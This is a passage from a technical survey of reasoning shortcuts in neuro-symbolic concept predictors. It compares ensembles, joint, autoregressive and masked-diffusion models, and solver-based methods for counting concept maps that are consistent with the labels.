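Faronius and Dos Martires also argue that independence does not limit what a system like DeepProbLog can express. DeepProbLog extends a Turing-complete probabilistic programming language, and programs in such a language can build dependent concepts from independent random choices.

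For example, suppose the designer changes the XOR program by adding a hidden coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 and a rule that tails reverses both digits. If the network is certain that the images show (1, 0), the resulting digits are (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) half the time, even though the coin is independent of the network's predictions. The label remains certain because the two digits always differ.

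Van Krieken and colleagues accept that this works but point out that it needs a different program with additional random choices. Benchmarks usually fix the program, so its concepts stay independent. The designer must also know about the swap in advance to write the coin rule. A designer could list the possible confusions for two digits, but not for BDD-OIA, which has an enormous number of shortcuts.

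Marra and colleagues reached a similar position in November 2026, after a workshop on neuro-symbolic methods. Their list of the field's misconceptions includes the idea that symbolic concepts must be independent. Several existing systems let concepts depend on each other directly, and DeepProbLog can express dependence through shared causes. Marra and colleagues see independence as a restriction of particular models, and think the results on shortcuts hold exactly when a designer imposes it. This view is compatible with the theorems, which concern networks that predict concepts separately under a fixed program.

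The remaining dispute is about how much this limit matters. The 2024 paper also claims that independence makes training difficult because the best solutions are often isolated. In the XOR task, an independent network cannot move gradually from certainty about (0, 1) to certainty about (1, 0) without giving wrong labels in between. The 2025 theorems do not address this claim, and the experiments give it little support. Independent networks learned the labels almost perfectly on both small tasks, though larger tasks might be harder.

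Neither side has tested scenes in which part of the view is hidden, where independence can fail even without a shortcut. If the traffic light hidden by a truck is red in 70% of such scenes and green in the rest, the correct belief gives 0.7 to "red only" and 0.3 to "green only". A network that predicts each color independently with those probabilities gives 0.21 to "both" and 0.21 to "neither", so 42% of its probability is on impossible combinations. For this reason, Van Krieken and colleagues call for benchmarks with incomplete views.

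### Why an average of independent networks can do it

The theorems apply to a single product of concept probabilities. An ensemble computes a weighted sum of several products:

p(c | x) = λ₁ p₁(c | x) + λ₂ p₂(c | x) + … ,

where each pₖ is an independent network and the weights λₖ add up to 1. Each network's possible assignments fill a grid, but the possible assignments of the average are the union of these grids, which need not be a grid itself. If one network is certain of (0, 1) and another of (1, 0), each has a grid with a single cell. Their average covers exactly the confusion set of the XOR task and never gives a wrong label.

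The average also keeps the fast reasoning that makes independence attractive. Its label probability is the weighted average of the members' label probabilities, so each member can use the same compiled circuit as before. Orbit-averaging, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf's correction, works for the same reason but needs only one trained network, whose predictions it averages over relabelings of the concepts.

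A mixture of two networks is enough to connect the isolated solutions. The weight can shift gradually from a network that predicts (0, 1) to one that predicts (1, 0), and the mixture predicts the correct label throughout. Covering all the assignments that a label allows can require many more networks. Van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2024 that the minimum number is the size of the smallest set of implicants that together cover those assignments.

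For the label "stop" in the driving task, two members are enough to give all three combinations probability 1/3. The first has weight 2/3 and assigns probability 1 to a pedestrian and 1/2 to a red light. The second has weight 1/3 and assigns probability 0 to a pedestrian and 1 to a red light.

Addition needs many more members, because each member can cover only one assignment. Ten pairs of one-digit numbers add up to 9, a hundred pairs of numbers with up to two digits add up to 99, and a thousand pairs with up to three digits add up to 999. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that mixtures of independent networks are generally an inefficient way to represent all the uncertainty the rules leave.

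## Single models that represent dependent concepts

An average of independent networks can represent conflicting readings, but some rules require a separate network for each reading. A single network avoids this if its prediction for one concept can depend on the value of another. Researchers have tried this for neuro-symbolic predictors with joint networks, autoregressive networks and masked diffusion models.

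### Joint and autoregressive networks

A *joint* network has one output for every possible assignment of concept values. For two digits that are each 0 or 1, it outputs four probabilities that add up to 1, so it can give (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of one half each and the other pairs zero. The drawback is that it needs 100 outputs for two digits from 0 to 9 and about 2.1 million for BDD-OIA.

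An *autoregressive* network predicts one concept at a time and takes the values of the earlier concepts as extra input:

p(c₁, c₂ | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁).

Every distribution over two concepts has this form. In the XOR task, the network can give the left digit a 50% chance of being a 1. If the left digit is a 1 and the label is "different", the network can then give the right digit a 100% chance of being a 0.

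Drawing one assignment from an autoregressive network takes one pass per concept, or 21 passes for BDD-OIA. Calculating the probability of a label is much harder. The compiled circuits that make this fast for independent networks no longer apply, because the probability of a concept such as a red light now depends on the values of the concepts before it. In the worst case, the network has to run once for every possible sequence of earlier values, which is again about 2.1 million runs for 21 yes-or-no concepts.

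### A loss that favors an even split

A network that can represent a mixture of readings will not necessarily learn one, because the ordinary label loss is equally low for an even split and for certainty about one permitted reading. van Krieken and colleagues therefore trained networks toward equal probability on every assignment that the label allows. If the knowledge gives label y for n assignments, their loss is

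−(1/n) Σ log (n · p(c | x)), summed over those n assignments c.

This is the KL divergence from the even split to the network's distribution. When the two digits differ in the XOR task, a network that gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) probability 0.5 each has a loss of 0. One that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.51, and one that is certain of a single pair has an infinite loss. The ordinary loss is 0 in all three cases.

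The two losses also push a joint network in different directions during training. Such a network computes a score for each assignment and converts the scores to probabilities. Under the ordinary loss, a training step raises the score of a permitted assignment in proportion to

p(c) × (1/P(y) − 1),

where P(y) is the current probability of the correct label. The assignment that is already ahead gains most, which is how the four-output network of Faronius and Dos Martires settled on one combination. Under the uniform-target loss, the change is proportional to 1/n − p(c). This raises the score of any assignment with less than its equal share and lowers the score of any assignment with more, so leads shrink.

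The loss has a term for every assignment that the label allows. The sum 5 in MNIST-Half allows four assignments, but under the rule "stop if at least one of 21 hazards is present", the label "stop" allows more than two million. The even split over these assignments can also be broader than the data justify, as happens with a network that reads the digits of MNIST-Half separately.

### Six combinations on two tasks

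van Krieken and colleagues combined the ordinary loss and the uniform-target loss with three kinds of network: independent, joint and autoregressive. They tested the six combinations on XOR MNIST, which has a shortcut, and on Traffic Lights MNIST, which has none for a network that reads each digit separately. Each result is an average over 20 runs of five passes through the training data, with the same untuned settings throughout. The table gives accuracies in percent and concept ECE in percentage points.

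| Network and loss | XOR: labels | XOR: concepts | XOR: ECE | Traffic Lights: labels | Traffic Lights: concepts | Traffic Lights: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, ordinary | 99.8 | 45.0 | 55.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.2 |
| Independent, uniform | 51.5 | 46.3 | 28.7 | 70.6 | 46.3 | 30.2 |
| Joint, ordinary | 99.7 | 53.6 | 45.0 | 99.9 | 69.3 | 29.7 |
| Joint, uniform | 99.7 | 45.6 | 6.6 | 99.9 | 75.7 | 0.8 |
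| Autoregressive, ordinary | 99.9 | 45.0 | 55.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| Autoregressive, uniform | 99.9 | 51.0 | 10.2 | 99.8 | 88.8 | 15.0 |

An aware network for the XOR task should get the labels right, read about half the digits correctly and have about 50% confidence in each. Only the joint and autoregressive networks with the uniform-target loss came close to this. With the ordinary loss, the autoregressive network did no better than the independent one, even though it can represent the even split. Its concept accuracy was 45%, which is what 9 correct runs out of 20 would give.

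The independent network with the uniform-target loss has a lower ECE than the one with the ordinary loss, but it did not learn the task. Its ECE of 28.7 also looks wrong, possibly because of a calculation error. A network that is 50% confident about each digit and classifies 46% of them correctly should have an ECE of about 4 points.

On Traffic Lights MNIST, the ordinary loss works well for the independent and autoregressive networks but not for the joint one. A joint network treats the three permitted combinations as unrelated outputs, so 27 maps are consistent, as with the three "stop" assignments in the driving task. Using a joint network therefore adds 26 shortcuts to a task that had none. The uniform-target loss makes the joint network's confidence reflect these shortcuts, with an ECE of 0.8, but the network still classifies only 75.7% of the digits correctly.

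The autoregressive network avoids this because its design is deliberately limited. It classifies both digits with the same small classifier, and its prediction for the right digit depends on the left one only through the value chosen for it and a single number computed from the left image. Van Krieken and colleagues first tried a version that received both full images, but it became overconfident in one combination, as the joint network did.

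The uniform-target loss lowers this well-designed network's concept accuracy from 99.9% to 88.8% and raises its ECE from 0.1 to 15.0, because it trains the network to be uncertain about digits that the labels determine. The errors probably come from pairs with a left 0 and a right 1. For these pairs, the target assigns each of the three permitted combinations a probability of one third, so the right digit has only a one-third chance of being a 1, and the network predicts a 0. If it makes this mistake on every such pair and no others, its accuracy should be about 88%.

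A designer must therefore check whether a task has shortcuts for the chosen network before choosing the loss. The uniform-target loss helps with the XOR task's shortcut but is harmful on Traffic Lights MNIST, where the ordinary loss is enough.

### Masked diffusion

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* combines dependent concepts with the fast reasoning that independent networks allow. Its model, NeSyDM, uses masked diffusion, a technique that also generates text. The network fills in a hidden assignment over several rounds:

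1. Replace every concept with a mask, a placeholder that carries no value.
2. Give the network the image and the partly masked assignment. It predicts each masked concept separately.
3. Draw a value for one of the masked concepts, or for several, and leave the others masked.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no masks remain.

This produces one assignment. Repeating the procedure gives a sample from the model's distribution over assignments. To predict a label, the designer applies the knowledge to each sampled assignment and takes the most common answer.

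Suppose the XOR label for an image is "different". In round one, the network gives each digit a 50% chance of being a 1. It samples only the left digit, say a 1, because sampling both at once would produce two equal digits half the time. In round two, that 1 is part of the input, so the network can be certain that the right digit is a 0. Half the samples end up as (1, 0) and half as (0, 1).

Each round treats the remaining concepts as independent, so the probability of the label given the concepts filled in so far is the same kind of sum used by networks that assume independent concepts, and existing circuits and sampling methods can compute it. The dependence between concepts comes from the sequence of rounds.

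### How NeSyDM trains without concept labels

Masked diffusion normally trains a network to recover hidden parts of complete examples. A neuro-symbolic predictor has no true concept assignments to hide, so NeSyDM draws candidates from the current model and strongly prefers those that give the correct label. On the digit tasks, it draws 1,024 candidates for each assignment it chooses. It then picks a random number t between 0 and 1 and masks each concept in the chosen assignment with probability t.

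The loss has three terms:

- The *unmasking term* is −(1/t) Σ log p(cᵢ | partly masked assignment, x), summed over the masked concepts. It trains the network to recover the hidden values.
- The *label term* is −log P(y | partly masked assignment, x). It trains the network to complete the assignment in a way that gives the correct label. If the label has several parts, each part has its own term.
- The *entropy term* is −H(q), where q is the distribution of the assignments that the model generates for the correct label. It keeps those assignments varied.

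For example, suppose the label is 5, the model has generated (3, 2), and the mask hides the right digit. Both the unmasking term and the label term then train the network to predict a 2 when the left digit is 3. If the model had instead generated (4, 1), they would train it to predict a 1 when the left digit is 4.

On the digit tasks, the weights are 0.0000015 for the unmasking term, 1 for the label term and 1.6 for the entropy term. The network therefore learns how concepts depend on each other almost entirely through the label term.

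A calculation for the XOR task shows why the entropy term needs a large weight. When the mask hides both digits, the network is in the same position as an independent network, and the label term pushes it toward certainty. With two concepts, this happens in one third of training steps on average. In those steps, an even split gives the correct label a probability of 1/2, which adds log 2 / 3, or about 0.23, to the average loss. The entropy of an even split is log 2, which the implementation divides by the number of concepts and multiplies by the weight. With a weight of 1.6, this lowers the loss by about 0.55, so the even split has a lower loss than certainty about one pair. With a weight below 2/3, certainty would have the lower loss.

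Computing the entropy of the generated assignments exactly is too hard, so *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* uses two approximations, both based on the predictions in the first round, when every concept is still masked. The *conditional* version measures the entropy of these predictions after discarding assignments with the wrong label, which requires a compiled circuit or a complete list of the assignments. The *unconditional* version ignores the label, so it is easy to compute but also rewards the model for putting probability on wrong answers.

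### Results against bears and independent networks

The table compares DeepProbLog, a bears ensemble of DeepProbLog networks and the two versions of NeSyDM on the two digit-addition tasks with shortcuts. Accuracies are in percent and concept ECE is in percentage points.

| Task and method | Labels | Concepts | Concept ECE | Labels, unseen sums | Concept ECE, unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
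| MNIST-Half: DeepProbLog | 98.2 | 42.8 | 69.4 | 5.8 | 86.7 |
| MNIST-Half: bears | 99.2 | 43.3 | 36.8 | 6.3 | 37.9 |
| MNIST-Half: NeSyDM, unconditional | 99.1 | 79.4 | 37.9 | 10.9 | 32.8 |
| MNIST-Half: NeSyDM, conditional | 99.1 | 71.2 | 4.6 | 28.3 | 11.2 |
| MNIST-Even-Odd: DeepProbLog | 70.8 | 0.4 | 81.0 | 7.3 | 85.4 |
| MNIST-Even-Odd: bears | 92.0 | 0.5 | 28.8 | 1.6 | 26.8 |
| MNIST-Even-Odd: NeSyDM, unconditional | 97.5 | 0.4 | 20.9 | 0.0 | 19.1 |
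| MNIST-Even-Odd: NeSyDM, conditional | 98.3 | 20.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 11.2 |

The NeSyDM figures average ten runs. The other figures come from the five runs behind the 2024 bears paper. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* re-evaluated those runs after finding errors in the metric code, and the corrected code explains why the BDD-OIA figures for bears differ between the two papers. Because the runs are the same, the agreement with the original MNIST-Half results does not independently confirm them. The NeSyDM results may also contain an error, because the concept ECE on unseen sums is identical for both tasks, at 11.17 with a spread of 1.35.

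Most of NeSyDM's improvement in calibration comes from the conditional entropy term. On the training sums of MNIST-Half, NeSyDM is about as well calibrated as bears when it uses the unconditional term, and its ECE is about an eighth as large when it uses the conditional term instead.

NeSyDM also reads more digits correctly, which is surprising because the labels do not favor the correct reading over the shortcuts. Part of the gain on MNIST-Half probably comes from weighing all the readings. A model that splits its probability evenly over the three readings and breaks ties at random gets all the 0s and 1s right and a third of the other digits. Its total accuracy is 62%, while a network with either shortcut gets 43%. The remaining gain must come from a bias in the network or its training that happens to favor the correct digits here and might favor wrong ones in another task.

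Accuracy also depends on how samples are turned into a single answer. One method takes the most common value for each digit separately, then adds the two. For the conditional version on MNIST-Half, this raised accuracy on unseen sums from 28% to 33%, but lowered it on the training sums from 99% to 60%. The method ignores the dependence between the digits, so the two values it chooses may not belong to the same reading.

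On BDD-OIA, NeSyDM had a label F1 of 61.7, about one point above bears, and a concept F1 of 18.5, about one point below.

NeSyDM also handles much larger problems. In one test, the network estimated the cost of crossing each cell of a 30 × 30 map, with five possible costs per cell, and a standard algorithm then found the lowest-cost path. NeSyDM found a lowest-cost path for 97.4% of the maps, compared with 80.9% for the best independent predictor with discrete costs. But this test used the unconditional entropy term, because the conditional one is too hard to compute for 900 cells. No experiment has shown that one version of NeSyDM can both handle problems of this size and reach the low calibration errors in the table.

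### A comparison with ontology rules

Mashkova and colleagues wrote the rules for their comparison of bears and NeSyDM in OWL 2 EL, a language for defining concepts and the relations between them. The Gene Ontology, which describes what genes do, and the clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT both use it. Their system, Moose, compiles rules such as "every 2 is even" and "every 2 has a 3 as its successor" into a circuit that can train a neural network. Training revealed some facts about each image, and the network had to learn the rest:

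- **Digit properties.** Training reveals up to three facts about a single digit, such as that it is even. That leaves five possible digits, while "even" and "prime" together leave only 2.
- **Digits one apart.** The right digit is one more than the left, with 0 following 9. Training also reveals whether some of the digits are prime or composite.
- **Digits two apart.** The right digit is two more than the left, and training reveals both kinds of property.
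- **New pizzas.** Training reveals the type of pizza, and the network must learn the toppings. The test uses five types that were not in training.
- **Pizza properties.** Training reveals a property such as "not vegetarian", which leaves three of the four types possible.
- **Spicy pizzas.** Training reveals that a pizza is spicy, and any of four toppings could be the reason.

The table gives concept accuracy before the slash and concept ECE after it. For pizzas, both refer to individual concepts such as toppings. Mashkova and colleagues trained NeSyDM both by estimating the label term from samples and by computing it directly from the circuit.

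| Task | Moose alone | With bears | With NeSyDM, sampled | With NeSyDM, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit properties | 48.1 / 10.6 | 50.1 / 3.9 | 46.6 / 6.0 | 49.4 / 5.1 |
| Digits one apart | 74.6 / 4.9 | 76.5 / 4.0 | 58.2 / 7.3 | 62.6 / 7.4 |
| Digits two apart | 96.1 / 1.1 | 89.2 / 5.6 | 62.7 / 4.6 | 60.1 / 7.9 |
| New pizzas | 68.1 / 30.8 | 68.6 / 28.2 | 72.2 / 7.5 | 67.4 / 30.8 |
| Pizza properties | 84.5 / 15.5 | 87.9 / 12.3 | 78.5 / 2.6 | 84.7 / 15.3 |
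| Spicy pizzas | 81.0 / 15.3 | 84.2 / 11.3 | 63.9 / 8.9 | 80.1 / 6.9 |

bears was more accurate than both versions of NeSyDM on five of the six tasks, though barely so on digit properties. At least one version of NeSyDM was better calibrated than bears on four. The overall pattern of better accuracy with bears and better calibration with NeSyDM therefore describes the last two pizza tasks well, but bears was better on both measures for digit properties and for digits one apart. On digits two apart, where the facts leave little doubt, Moose alone beat both.

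In a further 20 runs, bears was significantly more accurate than Moose alone on the last two pizza tasks, and sampled NeSyDM was significantly more accurate than Moose alone on the new pizzas. These tests did not compare bears with NeSyDM or cover calibration.

### The shortcut-consistency rate

Mashkova and colleagues also report a *shortcut-consistency rate*, which is meant to show how often a model is confidently wrong:

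rate = confidence × (1 − accuracy).

A lower rate is better, and bears had a lower rate than NeSyDM on all five tasks where it could be computed. On digits one apart, the rate was 18.0 for bears, 30.3 for sampled NeSyDM and 37.2 for the circuit version.

The rate is most informative on the pizza-properties task, where it concerns the type of pizza. All the methods predicted the right type about half the time, as expected if one type in four is settled and the model guesses among the other three. An ideally aware model would be certain about pizzas of the settled type and, for the rest, give each of the other three types a probability of one third. Its average confidence would be 50% and its rate 25. The rates were 49.8 for Moose alone, 30.3 for bears, 38.0 for sampled NeSyDM and 50.3 for the circuit version. Dividing by the error rates gives average confidences of about 100%, 60%, 73% and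 100%. bears therefore came closest to awareness about the pizza type, even though sampled NeSyDM was much better calibrated on individual concepts.

The circuit version is probably so confident because its label term treats the concepts as independent again. The model averages the predictions for each concept and then applies the rules to those averages. Training on labels then pushes it toward certainty, as it does with any independent network.

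A low rate does not by itself show that a model is aware. One baseline had the best rate, 6.9, on digits one apart, but it got only 35% of the digits right and had little confidence in anything. A network that is certain and right by luck would have a rate of zero, lower than an ideally aware model's.

Another experiment suggests that models that learn dependencies may fail on new combinations of concepts. Mashkova and colleagues trained models on pairs of digits one apart, using only pairs that start with an even digit, such as (2, 3), and tested them on pairs that start with an odd digit, such as (3, 4). Training covered all ten digits, but not these combinations. NeSyDM's accuracy fell from 59% on familiar pairs to 14% on new ones, while Moose alone stayed at about 70%. NeSyDM had probably learned which digits occur together in training as well as what the rules require. The experiment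 did not include bears.

### Cost and ease of use

bears is easier to add to an existing predictor. A designer can keep the network and the reasoning code and only has to add two terms to the loss and train several copies. NeSyDM needs a network that takes partly masked assignments as input, a sampling procedure and a new training loop. Both methods can reuse compiled rules, as the Moose experiments did.

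NeSyDM trains one network instead of several, but training still takes a long time. Each run in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* took between 1 and 17 hours on an older graphics card, and repeating all the runs would take about 600 hours. The digit tasks with shortcuts needed 500 passes through the training data.

Measuring concept confidence is also slower with NeSyDM, because it has to be estimated from samples. The BDD-OIA experiment used 1,000 sampled assignments per image. With 21 concepts and one round per concept, that takes 21,000 passes through the network, compared with 20 for a bears ensemble of 20 members. Each pass is fast here because the network has a single hidden layer and the image features need computing only once. With 1,000 samples, a concept's estimated probability has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Predicting only the label takes far fewer samples,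 and the paper recommends at least eight.

The sampling method also needs either rules that compile into a small circuit or a label that splits into separate parts, such as the cells of a path. If the label is a single yes or no and correct assignments are rare, most samples give the network no signal to learn from.

Both methods depend on settings that vary by task. For NeSyDM, the most important are the learning rate and the weight of the entropy term. This weight ranged from 0.002 for path planning to 2 for BDD-OIA. Setting it too high slows training, and setting it too low can leave the model overconfident. For bears, the equivalent setting is how strongly to reward disagreement.

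Tuning may have made the published results look better than a designer could expect in practice. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* chose the entropy weight by balancing accuracy against calibration on validation data, and measuring the calibration of concepts requires concept labels. Mashkova and colleagues chose every method's settings partly by digit accuracy and the shortcut-consistency rate, which also require concept labels. A designer without them would have to tune on label accuracy and the spread of the model's predictions, and neither paper reports how well NeSyDM performs when tuned that way.

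## Detecting shortcuts without concept labels

Tuning bears or NeSyDM well requires concept labels, as does checking whether their confidence in the concepts is justified. A designer who has only task labels can still find out whether more than one concept map fits the rules and the training data, but can't tell from these which map people intended.

In the XOR task, exchanging the names 0 and 1 throughout would leave the images, the labels and the rule "the digits differ" unchanged. A procedure that uses only these three things therefore cannot tell a network that reads the digits correctly from one that swaps them. According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, He and Li proved in 2025 that, more generally, labels identify the concepts only if the constraints from the rules and data have a single solution. If there are several, even unlimited data of the same kind cannot determine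 which is correct.

Labels for new combinations of concepts can sometimes rule out shortcuts. In MNIST-Half, one labeled example of 3 + 4 would expose both shortcuts, which answer 5 and 3 instead of 7. This doesn't work for the XOR task, because all four pairs already occur in training.

Without new labels, a designer can compare the concepts of several networks, count the consistent maps with a solver, or swap parts between trained models. All three methods can miss a shortcut, and comparing networks or swapping parts can also wrongly flag a network that has learned its concepts correctly.

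### Comparing the members of an ensemble

Disagreement between networks is the easiest signal to collect, because it needs only unlabeled inputs once the networks are trained. Suppose two networks have each learned one of the three consistent maps of MNIST-Half, and a designer shows both a picture of a 2 next to a 3.

| Reading by network 1 | Reading by network 2 | Entropy of the average | Which networks are right |
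|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (2, 3) | 0 | both |
| (3, 2) | (3, 2) | 0 | neither |
| (2, 3) | (3, 2) | 0.69 | network 1 |
| (3, 2) | (4, 1) | 0.69 | neither |

In all four cases the ensemble is certain that the sum is 5. The designer sees the entropy but not the last column, so the two cases with agreement look the same, and so do the two with disagreement.

Disagreement about a concept between two networks that fit the labels is strong evidence that the labels allow more than one meaning for it, because each network is a working example of a different meaning. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the labels allow only one. The entropy is zero whether both networks have learned shortcut A or both read the digits correctly. In either case, it wrongly suggests that the task determines how to read a 2 or a 3.

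An ensemble is more likely to give this false reassurance when training strongly favors one map. If each network independently learns map i with probability qᵢ, all M networks learn the same map with probability Σ qᵢᴹ. In the XOR task, where the two maps are about equally likely, five ordinary networks would all agree about 6% of the time. If training found one map 95% of the time, all five would agree about 77% of the time. This seems to be a problem on MNIST-Half, where an ordinary deep ensemble barely improved the concept calibration of Logic Tensor Networks.

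Badly trained members cause false alarms. Suppose one network reads a 0 next to a 1 as (1, 1). It disagrees with the others about the 0, even though the data determine what a 0 means. The designer can catch this mistake from the label, because the network's sum is 2 and the label is 1. A network that reads the pair as (1, 0) gets this sum right, and its mistake shows only on 0 + 0, which it answers with 2. The designer should therefore check each member's accuracy on every kind of training example before counting its disagreement as evidence of a shortcut. This check doesn't work on combinations outside the training data, because networks with different consistent maps can give different labels there.

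Marconato and colleagues had to tune the weight that bears puts on disagreement. Too small a weight leads to false reassurance, and too large a weight leads to false alarms.

Networks can also disagree about a concept whose meaning is not in question. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) trained five concept bottleneck models to recognize 200 bird species in photographs. Each model predicts named concepts and then computes the species from them, using a learned layer instead of fixed rules. The concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as "gray legs", that were labeled in the training data. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, the five models gave "gray legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The training labels had already fixed what "gray legs" means, so the disagreement must have come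 from the picture or from imperfect learning. The disagreement was still a useful warning, because the prediction for this bird was wrong.

Low entropy is therefore evidence of a settled meaning only if the ensemble covers enough of the consistent maps. At least two members must assign different meanings to every concept whose meaning is still open. The ensemble alone doesn't show whether it meets this condition.

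### Counting the consistent maps

A solver can answer that question from the rules, before anyone trains a network. In April 2026, Takemura and colleagues published a method that treats the readings as unknowns in a puzzle and the training labels as its constraints. They write the puzzle in answer set programming, a language in which the user describes what a solution must satisfy and a solver lists the solutions. The method has three steps:

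1. Check that the intended map satisfies all the constraints. If it doesn't, the rules or the data contain an error.
2. Exclude the intended map and search for another one that satisfies the constraints.
3. If there is none, report that the task has no shortcuts. Otherwise, list the maps found.

Specifying the intended map requires no annotation, because it maps each digit to itself.

If the solver finds a shortcut, a repair procedure picks a concept that the shortcut maps incorrectly and adds a constraint, or *pin*, that fixes that concept to its intended value. It then runs the search again. Each pin removes at least the shortcut that prompted it and never removes the intended map, so the procedure must end. In MNIST-Half, one pin is enough, because once 2 is fixed to its correct value, the sums force 3 and 4 to theirs. In practice, a designer would usually need concept labels to enforce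 a pin, so the procedure estimates how much annotation a task needs but does not remove the need for it.

Takemura and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks. Besides the digit and driving tasks, these included CLE4EVR, which asks whether objects in a rendered scene share attributes, and Kandinsky, which asks whether images of colored shapes follow the same pattern. SDD-OIA is a synthetic version of BDD-OIA. The solver stopped after 10,000 maps. The last column gives the number of pins from the better of two selection methods, greedy and random.

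| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if no two outputs share a value | Pins needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-Even-Odd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | not repaired |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | about 7, in 80% of runs |
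| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |

Each search took about half a second or less. The repair results are less encouraging. BDD-OIA needed a pin on all 21 concepts and Kandinsky on all 8, which amounts to specifying what every concept means.

The failures on SDD-OIA are also hard to explain. After a concept is pinned, every remaining map is correct on that concept, so the next pin must go to a different one. The published procedure should therefore finish in at most 21 steps on a task with 21 outputs, yet the greedy version had not finished after 100. The experiments may have encoded this task differently from the published description.

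The column for maps in which no two outputs share a value needs care, because the published version of the method searches only those maps. On MNIST-Half it finds no shortcuts, because both real ones use one value for two digits. A designer who relied on this default setting would wrongly conclude that the task is safe, even though ordinary training reliably goes wrong on it. The broader search, which Takemura and colleagues also ran, avoids this error.

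A quicker check tests whether any two concepts can be swapped without changing a label. It finds the confusion between pedestrians and red lights, but Takemura and colleagues show that it can miss others. For example, suppose three outputs must take the values 0, 1 and 2, each one more than the one before, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but rotating all three does not, so (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) satisfy the rules as well as (0, 1, 2).

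### How many shortcuts MNIST-Even-Odd has

The solver's count of 35 differs from the usual figure for MNIST-Even-Odd, which is 49. Solving the equations by hand shows which is right. The four training sums with even digits require

- φ(0) + φ(6) = 6
- φ(4) + φ(6) = 10
- φ(4) + φ(8) = 12
- φ(2) + φ(8) = 10

If φ(6) = a, then φ(0) = 6 − a, φ(4) = 10 − a, φ(8) = 2 + a and φ(2) = 8 − a. All five values lie between 0 and 9 only if a is between 1 and 6, which gives six solutions. The odd digits have equations of the same form and also have six solutions. Even and odd digits never appear in the same training pair, so any solution for one group can be combined with any solution for the other. That makes 6 × 6 = 36 consistent maps, of which 35 are shortcuts.

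Marconato and colleagues take the figure of 49 from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. It probably comes from letting the network also output the value 10, which makes a = 0 possible and gives 7 × 7 = 49 maps. Even then, one of the 49 would be the intended map.

The list of maps also shows how large an ensemble should be. Suppose two networks each learn one of the 36 maps at random. They have a one in six chance of agreeing on all the even digits and the same chance for the odd ones. In about 31% of such ensembles, at least five digits would look settled, although none of the ten is. With five networks, the figure falls to about 0.15%. Real training may favor some maps over others, in which case an ensemble of ordinary networks would do worse.

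When a task has too many maps to list, a designer can run one search per concept for a consistent map that gets that concept wrong. Finding one shows that the concept is open to a shortcut. The result doesn't depend on which maps training happens to find.

### Why counting is hard

One alternative map is enough to prove that a task has shortcuts, and checking it against the constraints is quick. Proving that no alternative exists is harder. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is *coNP-complete*, meaning it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. No known method can decide this quickly in every case.

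The proof turns any formula into a task whose shortcuts match the formula's solutions one to one. Each variable gets two network outputs, one for the variable and one for its negation, and there are two concept values, "true" and "false". A map that assigns different values to the two outputs in each pair therefore sets every variable to true or false. The intended map sets every variable to true. The construction adds an extra variable that the formula requires to be false, so the intended map is never a solution. A final rule makes the intended map consistent regardless of the formula, and makes any other map consistent exactly when it solves the formula.

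The same construction shows that counting shortcuts is as hard as counting a formula's solutions, a *#P-complete* problem. These results describe the worst case, and a rule set from a real application may be much easier. They do mean that a solver can run out of time on a large task without finding a shortcut, which doesn't prove that none exists.

### What a solver needs to know about the data

Another counter, countrss, comes with rsbench, the collection of tasks in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. It represents a concept map as a grid of zeros and ones, with a column for each true concept value, a row for each predicted value, and exactly one 1 in every column. For each combination of concepts in the training data, a logical formula requires the predicted values to give the right label. A program then counts the grids that satisfy all the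 formulas, exactly for small tasks and approximately for larger ones. The count includes the intended map, so a result above 1 means the task has shortcuts.

The paper shows how much the count depends on the data, using tasks in which three images each show a 0 or a 1.

| Rule for the label | All eight combinations in training | One example in training |
|---|---|---|
| AND (all three are 1) | 6 | 48 if its label is 1, 336 if its label is 0 |
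| XOR (an odd number are 1) | 24 | 192 |

These numbers follow if each predicted digit depends on a different true digit. There are six ways to pair predicted digits with true digits, and for each pair the network can keep the digit's value, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1, which gives 6 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 384 candidate maps. If training includes all eight combinations of digits, only the six maps that reorder the digits fit the AND labels. For XOR, maps that also flip any two digits fit too, for a total of 6 × 4 = 24.

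The count depends just as much on the network's design. A network that processed all three images together could map each of the eight combinations to any of the four with the same XOR label, giving 4⁸ = 65,536 consistent maps instead of 24. In countrss, a designer can add constraints that describe the network, but the count is only as accurate as those constraints.

Both counters also require a list of the concept combinations that occur in the data, which task labels don't fully determine. In MNIST-Half, the label 5 always comes from 2 + 3, but the label alone would also allow 1 + 4. A designer who assumed that both pairs occur would add the equation φ(1) + φ(4) = 5. Since φ(1) = 1, this forces φ(4) = 4, φ(2) = 2 and φ(3) = 3, so the solver would find no shortcuts. Leaving out a pair that does occur can inflate the count instead. Without 2 + 4, it rises from 3 maps to 20.

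It is therefore safer to include only combinations that the designer knows are present. Each true constraint can only remove maps, so a short list may make the count of shortcuts too high but cannot exclude a real one. Takemura and colleagues relied on this for the driving tasks, where they wrote eight symbolic examples by hand instead of using the full dataset. Their counts for those tasks may include shortcuts that the real training data would rule out.

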